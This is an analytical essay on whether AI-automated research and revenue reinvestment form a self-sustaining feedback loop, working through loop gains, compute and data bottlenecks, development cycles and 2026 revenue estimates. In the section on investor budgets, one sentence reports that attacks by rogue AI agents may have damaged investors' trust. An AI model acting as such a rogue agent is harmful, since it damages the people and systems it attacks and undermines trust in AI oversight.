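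Better algorithms don't let a company run more useful experiments if those experiments have to scale with the best current models. Suppose a company uses 300 units of compute to train its largest model and 100 for research, and an experiment needs at least a thousandth of the compute of the largest training run to be informative. Each experiment then uses 0.3 units, so the company can run 333. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the company can train a much better model with the same 300 units. But an experiment still needs 0.3 units to be informative about that model, so the company can still run only 333. Whitfill and Wu explain that better algorithms increase effective training compute and effective research compute in equal proportion, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

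If a company could predict the results of large training runs just as well from experiments a tenth as large, it could run ten times as many with the same compute. But one such advance would raise the limit on experiments only once. To keep experiments from holding back a growing AI workforce, AI would have to keep getting better at this kind of prediction, which is hard if an idea's value changes with scale.

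### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

The value of the most important ideas in language modelling does seem to change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) set out to explain an earlier estimate that pre-training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it needed. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The combined gain was 7.9-fold, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

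The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the compute that the general trend among notable models implies for 2023, though the largest training runs used more. They then added other gains, some from published estimates.

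| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Other changes included in the estimate | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Measured efficiency can therefore rise simply because companies use more compute. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models with the same transformer design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over a simpler transformer doesn't grow.

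This matters for the threshold because estimates of *r* come from years in which compute grew quickly. For training runs of 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, which are tiny by current standards, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency may have risen only about 20-fold over the period, or about 31% a year, compared with 110% a year for runs that grew with the compute available. For the same growth in research effort, the slower rate implies an *r* only 37% as high, so an *r* of 1.5 would become 0.55.

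These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest network in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in the trend would change the 352-fold gain considerably. Better settings for the LSTM might also have narrowed its gap with the transformer. The estimate the researchers wanted to explain is still 6.5 times the total, and they left out improvements after 2023, including newer reinforcement learning methods. But the transformer's advantage was already growing within the range they tested.

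### When better algorithms alone stop helping

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model. The usual assumption is that capability *C* equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, *A* · *T*. In the extreme model,

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where min(*A*, *T*) is the smaller of the two. With *T* fixed at 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000 under both assumptions. Raising *A* further to 1,000 increases it to 100,000 under the usual assumption, but leaves it at 10,000 in the extreme model. From that point, the elasticity of capability to algorithms is zero, and so is the loop gain, until the company gets more compute.

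A shortage of compute can also cause AI researchers to miss good ideas. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm might do worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones. AI researchers limited to small experiments would probably discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a more hopeful explanation for the historical pattern. Researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because their companies kept buying more compute. If the stock of chips stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for algorithms that use small training runs well, as university groups already do to some extent. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. Past progress at small scale is a poor test of this idea, because the leading companies had little reason to pursue such progress. In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*,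 the research organisation Forethought similarly distinguishes the most important question, what algorithms could achieve with total compute held constant, from narrower questions that are easier to study.

Even if better software exists, a company may not have enough compute to run it. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, AI far beyond broad competence needs 100 times as much compute as broadly competent AI, and the compute available grows by 28% a year. A company that starts with twice the compute it needs for broadly competent AI would wait almost 16 years before it could run the more advanced AI. If compute instead grew 3.3-fold a year, in line with recent chip supply, the wait would be a little over three years.

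### Whether data is the scarce input

Some of what researchers count as progress in algorithms may be progress in data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that few truly algorithmic improvements of recent years had a massive effect. The main exception is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, together with a training stage between pre-training and final training, and both depend on good datasets.

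Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared progress from newer models with progress from newer data. They changed the model from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and the data from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, but Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

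Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from better data at threefold or less, but call this figure highly uncertain. They ran no experiments on data, and text-prediction scores are hard to compare between datasets. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better data and a few scale-dependent changes may together explain most software progress, although different assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold.

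If data matters this much, AI that improves only model designs and training code will soon run short of data. But AI can also help produce data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of pre-training text gives a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of problems and environments for later training. AI systems could help design these, as DeepSeek's agent already has. Better algorithms may also let models learn more from the same data.

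Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of examples of people doing every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop progress from accelerating.

The feedback loop also needs data only on the abilities used in AI research, not on every job. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" abilities from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Coding and optimisation are easy to check, so AI could generate much of its own training data for them. AI research might then speed up while progress in other fields lagged. This argument is less convincing for research judgement, because no program can quickly check whether a research direction was well chosen.

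### Work that has to happen in sequence

Even with enough chips and data, some steps in research have to wait for others. Each adjustment to a model's weights during training starts from the result of the previous one, so a company with twice as many chips can run twice as many experiments at once but can't necessarily finish each one in half the time. Researchers also need the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

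The Jones equation sets no limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. With a crowding exponent λ of 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast and finish a year's work in a little over two hours. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) finds this kind of extrapolation implausible. He argues that no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

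Trammell therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of the factory and software for managing teams of AI agents. Effective research effort is the smaller of two amounts: the effort the company has and the effort its tools allow it to use at once.

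Trammell's three cases translate into the Jones equation. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, while steady growth requires only 1.78 times as many. If the number who can usefully work at once also doubles, progress accelerates as before. If that number rises by a factor between 1.78 and 2, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If it rises by a factor of exactly 1.78, growth stays exponential, perhaps at a higher rate than before automation, so an *r* above 1 does not by itself guarantee acceleration.

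AI systems that do research may be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. Copies of a model can share code, experiment records and background knowledge without years of training. Trammell expects this to bring a large but limited one-time increase in how many can work together. At present, copies of a model also tend to share biases, which makes them less useful as a team than equally able but more varied researchers. AI could still speed up research if the models become more capable, without an increase in the number of copies.

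Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the limit on parallel work rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun for a fixed time, to find the point where extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far that point can move.

### How the development cycle limits acceleration

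An improvement can't help to make the next one until it has passed through development, training and evaluation. Burtsev calculates how fast the effect of a small improvement can grow if this cycle takes a fixed time. In the limiting case, research is so fast that the cycle is the only delay. The effect then grows once per cycle by a factor equal to the reproduction number, the strength of the feedback relative to the growing difficulty of research. Its growth rate is

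ln(reproduction number) / length of cycle.

If the reproduction number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can at most double every six months, however much research the company does. The table uses Burtsev's full equation to show how the doubling time approaches this limit. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year at the starting pace and that β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, is 0.5.

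| Pace of research relative to start | Time for the effect of an improvement to double |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 months |
| 10 | 8.0 months |
| 100 | 6.2 months |
| Unlimited | 6.0 months |

The first tenfold increase in pace cuts the doubling time by almost two thirds, and the second cuts it by less than a quarter. After that, only a shorter cycle or stronger feedback would make much difference. If training and evaluation take three months of a six-month cycle, even instant research leaves a cycle of three months. A loop just above the threshold is much slower. With a reproduction number of 1.1 and a six-month cycle, doubling takes at least 3.6 years.

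Burtsev chose half a year as a plausible delay but did not measure it. A single figure also doesn't distinguish quick routes to improvement, such as faster kernels, from slow ones, such as new training methods. The quick routes can sustain acceleration only if they keep producing gains. Limits on parallel work may also slow research before the development cycle becomes the main constraint.

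## Reinvesting revenue in compute

A company that runs short of chips can buy more if its models earn enough. It can use those chips, along with data it buys, to train better models, which bring in more revenue. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains why this loop might reinforce itself. With twice as many chips, a company can run twice as many copies of its model for customers and also train a better model, so its revenue may more than double.

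The threshold for software alone leaves this loop out because it holds the stock of chips constant. Chips that a company buys with its revenue are part of the feedback, while money from investors remains an outside input. Data can also enter the loop, since a richer company can pay for more training problems and economic growth generates data. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software loop, partly because large data centres can take years to build.

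### Profit and loop gain

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output. They are describing increasing returns, where 1% more AI leads to more than 1% more output. This is different from profit, because a company can be profitable without increasing returns or have increasing returns while losing money.

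Two hypothetical companies each start with $1 billion worth of compute a year. Company P earns $3 billion from it, and each doubling of its compute multiplies its revenue by 1.5. Company Q earns $0.3 billion, but each doubling multiplies its revenue by 2.5.

| Yearly cost of compute ($ billion) | P's revenue ($ billion) | Q's revenue ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
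| 4 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| 32 | 22.8 | 29.3 |
| 64 | 34.2 | 73.2 |

P's first doubling of compute costs an extra $1 billion and brings in an extra $1.5 billion in revenue, so it is a good investment. But to double its compute again, P has to double its spending, while its revenue has risen by only half. The loop gain is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, which is about 0.58.

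Q's first doubling costs $1 billion and brings in only $0.45 billion. Q's loop gain is still 1.32, because its revenue grows faster than its spending on compute. The fifth doubling is the first that pays for itself, but Q depends on investors until after the sixth, when its revenue covers the whole cost of its compute.

Profit still matters because it determines whether a company has a reason to keep buying chips. P's third doubling would cost $4 billion and bring in $3.4 billion, so P would do better to stop after the second. 80,000 Hours expects that, without robots, another AI chip will also earn less than it costs once everyone has the equivalent of 100 PhDs checking every small decision.

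### Loops that reinforce each other

Two loops can be subcritical separately and supercritical together. Suppose that improvements in software and compute have the following effects after one pass round the loop:

| Change | Further gain in software | Further gain in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1% better software | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1% more compute | 0.6% | 0.5% |

If software affected only software, a 1% improvement would shrink to 0.8%, then 0.64%, and fade away. An increase in compute that affected only compute would fade faster. But better software also pays for more compute, which further improves the software. With these links, an initial 1% improvement in software leads to gains of 0.80% in software and 0.30% in compute after one pass, 1.07% and 0.54% after five, and 1.73% and 0.86% after ten.

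The gains settle into a fixed proportion, with software gaining twice as much as compute. A gain of 2% in software and 1% in compute leads to gains of 2.2% and 1.1% on the next pass. Both gains have grown by a factor of 1.1, so the pair is supercritical. This factor is called the dominant eigenvalue of the table, and it plays the same role for several linked loops as the loop gain does for one.

A shortcut gives the same answer when each loop is subcritical on its own. The pair is supercritical if the product of the two cross-effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls, where a loop's shortfall is 1 minus its own gain. Here the cross-effects give 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and the shortfalls give 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the pair is supercritical. If both cross-effects were half as strong, their product would be 0.045 and the pair would be subcritical.

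Davidson and colleagues derive a condition of this kind for any number of linked loops. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to five quantities that build up over time: algorithmic efficiency, data, training compute, experiment compute and inference compute. Each entry in their table gives the percentage by which a 1% larger stock of one quantity raises the yearly additions to another. Self-sustaining acceleration again requires the table's dominant eigenvalue to be above 1.

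### Three channels in one condition

Cunningham and colleagues show that this eigenvalue condition reduces to a sum of three channels. Improvement in algorithms sustains itself if the following total is above 1:

loop gain of the software loop
+ (elasticity of revenue to capability × elasticity of capability to training compute and data)
+ (elasticity of revenue to capability × elasticity of capability to algorithms × long-run elasticity of algorithms to research compute).

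Research compute here means the chips that run experiments and AI researchers. "Revenue" can mean one company's revenue or the output of a whole economy. The formula assumes that purchases of chips and data grow in proportion to revenue. It also assumes that neither the direct effect of algorithms on further algorithmic progress nor the training channel is self-sustaining on its own.

Suppose, using invented values, that returns to research are 1.2 and that 1% more capability raises research effort by 0.75% and revenue by 0.6%. Also suppose that capability rises by 0.5% for each 1% improvement in algorithms or 1% increase in training compute, and by 0.1% for each 1% increase in data, and that 1% more research compute eventually makes algorithms 0.8% more efficient.

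| Channel | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Software loop | 1.2 × 0.75 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Training compute and data | 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.1) | 0.36 |
| Research compute | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.24 |
| Total | | 1.05 |

This company would be well below the threshold if its stocks of chips and data were constant, but slightly above it if it reinvested its revenue. The training channel doesn't require AI to do any research, because a company could sell its models, buy chips with the proceeds and train larger models with the same algorithms.

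### An economy-wide threshold

Davidson and colleagues use their condition to estimate how much work AI would have to take over before the whole economy grew explosively. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on labour's share of the economy, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI performs. If AI took over the same share of tasks in every sector, including research, 13% would be enough for explosive growth, and 8% would double the economy's long-run growth rate.

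Automating a task in chip research moves the economy about ten times as far toward the threshold as automating a task in the production of goods and services, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold, which is almost five doublings of computing power for each doubling of investment.

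Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13% figure rests on a generous assumption. In their basic model, slow growth in the tasks only people can do never holds back the rest of the economy. If it did, explosive growth would require AI to keep taking over new tasks fast enough, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research.

The speed of an explosion is equally uncertain. In a simple simulation without such bottlenecks, output diverges to infinity within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Close to the threshold, the same process could take many decades. Burtsev's formula for the development cycle gives a similar result. If the combined gain is 1.05 and each pass takes two years, the effect of an improvement takes at least 28 years to double.

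### A rough estimate for one company

The training channel is the easiest to estimate for a single company. In August 2026 the forecasting group AI Futures Project reported that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI. Cunningham and colleagues put the elasticity of capability to training compute at about 6.5, on a scale where one ECI point multiplies capability by *e*. Ten times as much training compute therefore adds about 15 points.

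Put together, these figures imply that ten times as much training compute brings ten times as much revenue, which could pay for ten times as much compute again. The exact calculation is

(ln 10 / 15) × 6.5 = 1.00.

Taken literally, this estimate would put a leading AI company at the threshold before AI contributed anything to its research. Even weak feedback through software would then push the company past the threshold. But the estimate falls considerably if revenue grows more slowly relative to capability.

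| Revenue growth | Rise in ECI over the same period | Gain of the training channel |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (AI Futures Project's fit) | 15 points | 1.00 |
| 7-fold (upper end of its estimate of current yearly growth) | 15 points | 0.84 |
| 5-fold (lower end) | 15 points | 0.70 |
| 4.7-fold (OpenAI and Anthropic together, 2025) | 14 points | 0.72 |
| 7.5-fold (the same companies in 2026, annualised) | 14 points | 0.94 |

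AI Futures Project uses the lower rates because it expects Anthropic's tenfold yearly growth to slow soon. The last two rows combine revenue estimates from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) with Epoch AI's figure that the best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The combined figures exclude the growth Anthropic gets by taking market share from OpenAI, which cannot last.

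### What the estimate leaves out

All five rows are based on the assumption that better models caused all of the revenue growth. Revenue and capability have risen together, but revenue also grows as more people discover what existing models can do. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. AI Futures Project adds that companies can earn more by raising their profit margins or devoting more of their compute to customers. If half of the growth, measured in doublings, would have happened without better models, the first row's gain would fall from 1 to 0.5.

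A similar problem affects a comparison by 80,000 Hours, which reports that AI companies increase their compute 3- to 4-fold a year and their revenue 4- to 5-fold. Algorithms improved during the same period and would have raised revenue even on a fixed stock of chips, so the faster growth in revenue may not reflect increasing returns to compute.

Revenue growth also increases spending on chips by less than the estimate assumes. Cunningham and colleagues report that investors, rather than customers, provide much of the money that AI companies spend. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue and receives another $20 billion a year from investors. If the investors' contribution stays the same, 1% more revenue increases the company's $30 billion budget by only about 0.33%, so a loop gain of 1 would fall to about 0.33.

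Investors may also give a company more money when its models improve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how a company's whole budget responds to capability, including what it can raise by borrowing or selling shares. The budget could respond more strongly than revenue does, but that response depends on expectations and could reverse quickly. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) suggests that recent attacks by rogue AI agents may already have damaged investors' trust.

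Compute prices also change. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that they used to fall by about 30% a year, but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If a 10% increase in spending pushes prices up by 5%, it buys less than 5% more compute, which roughly halves the loop gain. Todd thinks the rent for an Nvidia H100 chip could eventually rise from about $2 an hour towards a white-collar wage of $50, since one chip can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. At $50 an hour, a dollar of revenue would buy a twenty-fifth as much compute.

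A shortage of one component can have the same effect. S&P Global (2026) reports that AI data centres have become a major source of demand for memory chips. Since March, analysts have raised their forecast of Micron's 2027 revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, by 50%. They raised their profit forecasts by more, partly because of higher prices. Some of the money spent on AI therefore becomes suppliers' profit instead of buying more chips, although suppliers can use that profit to build factories.

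### Revenue in 2026

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very fast. You and Bye put it, annualized from recent months, at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it was about $105 billion, with over $40 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic.

The companies' revenue figures are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts the full price when customers buy access through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Growth may have slowed during 2026. The combined total nearly doubled in the first three months and then took about four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates and amounts are too uncertain to take literally.

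You and Bye consider two explanations for the surge. It may be a single spurt that began when coding agents became good enough for everyday work, much as ChatGPT caused a jump in 2023. Or each new level of capability may open a new market, in which case revenue could keep rising as long as models improve. The loop gain would be much higher in the second case, but both explanations fit the figures so far.

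Spending is harder to track than revenue. Cunningham and colleagues found no time series of estimates for the companies' total research spending. Without one, outsiders can't work out how much of each additional dollar of revenue goes toward better models, or how much of that spending investors would have to keep funding.

### Chips, power and the size of the economy

The supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, more slowly than the two companies' revenue. They can grow faster than the supply for a time by taking chips from other users, but the industry as a whole can't. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first three months of 2026. Todd thought it could not sustain that pace because there wasn't enough compute to serve its customers.

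More money also can't immediately provide electricity or permission to build. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Over three years, the cancelled projects were worth $85 billion.

The size of the economy also limits revenue growth. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn roughly a thousandth of what the world produces. You and Bye calculate that if the industry's revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the present world economy in about six years, though they don't offer this as a forecast. Within that time, either revenue growth will slow or AI will have transformed the economy.

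So far, the wider economy has responded far less to AI progress than AI companies' revenue has. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three years. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year during that time, the calculation that gave about 1 for a single company gives about 0.001 for the economy.

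Executives may underestimate what is coming, but the gap is so large that even if they were off by a factor of 100, this channel would reach only about 0.1. The gap also supports an objection that Fortune attributes to the economist Benjamin Moll, that AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. Business adoption is growing slowly by comparison. In August 2026 the share of firms paying for AI rose by 0.4 percentage points to 56.1%, according to an index that the payments company Ramp bases on its customers' spending.

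An AI company can grow much faster than the economy by attracting a larger share of existing spending. As that share approaches its limit, the company's revenue can grow only as fast as the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues call this danger "running out of GDP", where GDP is the total value of what an economy produces. Investment in chips could then keep growing rapidly only if AI made the rest of the economy much more productive.

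## Whether today's feedback is above or below the threshold

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues used numerical estimates to test whether the feedback met the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. They concluded that it was still too weak but seemed to be getting stronger. Their figures, which cover only the software loop, imply a loop gain of about 0.56.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

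Cunningham and colleagues set returns to research at 1, with algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripling every year. They set the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency at 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency raises the ECI by 0.065 points.

They found almost no evidence on the remaining factor in the loop gain, the elasticity of research effort to capability, so they worked out how large it would have to be:

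1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154.

For feedback to reach the threshold, each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. They took the uplift at the start as 1, because studies from that time had not clearly shown any speed-up, and the uplift at the end as 4, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

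ln 4 / 16 = 0.087,

or about 9% per point. (These percentages are logarithmic rates, which are close to ordinary percentages when they are this small.) Multiplying 0.087 by 6.5 gives the loop gain of 0.56.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high. They also note that research effort rises by less than the uplift in people's work. Under Cotra's square-root rule, four times the labour only doubles research effort, which lowers the loop gain to 0.28.

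The estimate would also be higher if AI was slowing programmers down in early 2025, as METR's randomised trial found. The uplift would then have risen from 0.84 to 4, and the loop gain would be 0.63. The survey and the 16-point gap also refer to different models. The gain would be 0.64 if Mythos Preview was 14 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 0.50 if it was 18 points above. Whitfill and Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

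### How easily the verdict changes

The pace of algorithmic progress has a much larger effect. The calculations in the next table vary only the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, using published estimates, and keep research effort growing threefold a year and the elasticity of capability at 6.5. The last two columns assume that uplift rose from 1 to either 4 or 2 over the same 16 points. The 2 is the top of the 1.4 to 2 range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026.

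| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Loop gain with 4x uplift | Loop gain with 2x uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5-fold | 13.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10-fold | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With tenfold progress and a fourfold uplift, the loop is supercritical. Every other combination in the table is subcritical.

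But the supercritical case doesn't fit well with other data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At an elasticity of 6.5, 4.5-fold growth in compute adds about 10 ECI points a year, and tenfold progress in algorithms adds another 15. The total of 25 is far above the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. Threefold progress in algorithms gives 17, which is much closer.

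If compute and algorithms really have grown at the faster rates, the elasticity must be about 3.7 instead of 6.5 to produce 14 points a year. With a fourfold uplift, the loop gain is then 0.67. Training compute could also explain the discrepancy, but only if it had stopped growing, which is hard to believe when the supply of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year.

The supercritical result also depends on research effort having grown slowly. If effort grew more than about 3.7-fold a year, the gain would drop below 1 even with tenfold progress and an elasticity of 6.5. Effort could now be growing that fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues kept the threefold figure because they think inference is still a small part of research spending, and because their estimate of algorithmic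 progress dates from 2024.

They also describe a way to estimate the missing factor without relying on people's own reports of their productivity. A gain of one ECI point improves AI researchers about as much as running 15% to 30% more of them, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues derive from a 2023 study of how developers can trade training compute for inference compute. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of a company's research spending that goes to running AI. If that share is 20%, one point adds 3% to 6% to total research effort, and the loop gain is between 0.2 and 0.4.

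Even at the top of the 15% to 30% range, the loop would reach the threshold this way only if AI inference made up at least half of all research spending. No company has published this figure. The range is also out of date and combines results from separate studies of different tasks and models, so this estimate is no more reliable than the one from the survey.

### What the acceleration at Anthropic changes

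Seven weeks after the calibration appeared, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If a subcritical loop multiplies long-run growth by 1/(1 − loop gain), a lasting pace of 1.9 requires a gain of

1 − 1/1.9 = 0.47.

This is close to the calibration's 0.56, but the agreement is weak evidence for either figure. The 1.9 is the speedup in capability progress. Algorithmic progress alone must have sped up by more, perhaps 2.4 to 2.8 times, which would raise the gain to 0.57 to 0.64. Removing the part of the acceleration that METR doesn't attribute to AI lowers the gain again.

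The formula also gives a value below 1 for any finite pace, so it shows only that a subcritical loop could have produced the acceleration.

Timing also matters, because the formula describes the pace that a loop eventually reaches. If β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, has the illustrative value of 0.5, a loop with a gain of 0.47 would speed up progress by only about 25% in its first year. For the pace to rise from 1 to 1.9 within a year of the feedback starting, the gain in the same equation would have to be about 1.1, or 0.71 if β were 1.

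The acceleration may also have begun with a jump in research effort. If λ, the exponent for crowding, is 0.6, an almost threefold rise in effort would immediately bring the pace to 1.9, regardless of the loop gain. Anthropic could have had such a jump when coding agents became good enough for everyday research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, suggests that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. The measured pace is therefore compatible with a loop gain above or below the threshold.

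Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the finding strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. He assesses the second claim by going through the feedback loop in three stages.

In the first stage, more capable models add to research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to, because a moderate rise in the ECI brought a large increase in labour.

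The second runs from labour to total research effort. Progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. Davidson says this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which imply that extra labour would hardly have helped. Progress could still slow if experiments become scarce later, or if the best new algorithms only work at larger training scales.

The third stage runs from research effort back to capability. Davidson thinks it is a little stronger than he had assumed, because some recent progress, such as from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has reason to raise their estimate of this stage by more, since something must have made progress faster. Overall, he concludes that it "could go either way". He adds that full automation would make progress two to three times as fast even without continuing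 acceleration, and that society couldn't handle that pace.

### Whether the gain is rising

An average over 16 ECI points can hide a recent change. If a loop's gain rose from 0.3 in early 2025 to 0.9 in late 2026, its average would be unremarkable even though the loop was by then close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think research effort is probably becoming more responsive to capability. They point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

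Staff surveys support the same conclusion. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of about 4 with Mythos Preview, about 6 with Mythos 5 and about 12 with an internal model in October 2026. Even taken at face value, these answers don't imply an average gain above 1. With returns to research of 1, a rise in uplift from 1 to 12 reaches the threshold only if it takes 16 ECI points or fewer. Opus 4.8 was already 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's internal models are better than any it has released.

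The latest step could be steeper than the average. An increase in uplift from 6 to 12 implies a gain above 1 if the newer model scored less than 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. A 4-point difference would give a gain of 1.13, and an 8-point difference would give 0.56. These figures assume that research effort consists entirely of labour, and they take informal answers literally. They would halve if labour and experiments mattered equally.

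Other evidence doesn't depend on how productive people feel. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview beat the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in coding inference suggests the company has found AI labour increasingly worth paying for, although the share may have started close to zero. Both results fit a rising gain, but neither measures how much research effort an additional ECI point brings.

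Using METR's tests of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If tests stop registering improvements at the top of their range, a large real improvement will look small, and estimates of the response per ECI point will be too high.

A rising gain can also fall when an input runs short. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

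### Naam's case for a much weaker loop

The futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam puts the loop gain much lower. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and estimates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a loop gain of 0.1 to 0.2. At that gain, with the calibration's other values, each ECI point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort, and 16 points would add 28% to 64%.

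Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself and is superhuman in some narrow fields. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that high figures for AI use lead to much smaller gains in progress. Ideas also get harder to find, so keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and developers may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing. He saw no signs of runaway acceleration when he published the essay on 27 September, though he noted that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

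METR's report weakens the claim about acceleration. A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 would eventually make progress only 1.11 to 1.25 times as fast, below even the 1.3 times that would not have surprised METR. To keep his estimate, Naam would have to attribute much of the speed-up to causes other than AI or to a temporary jump.

Naam's argument about real research holds up better. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which he published in November, examines data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* would predict. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures.

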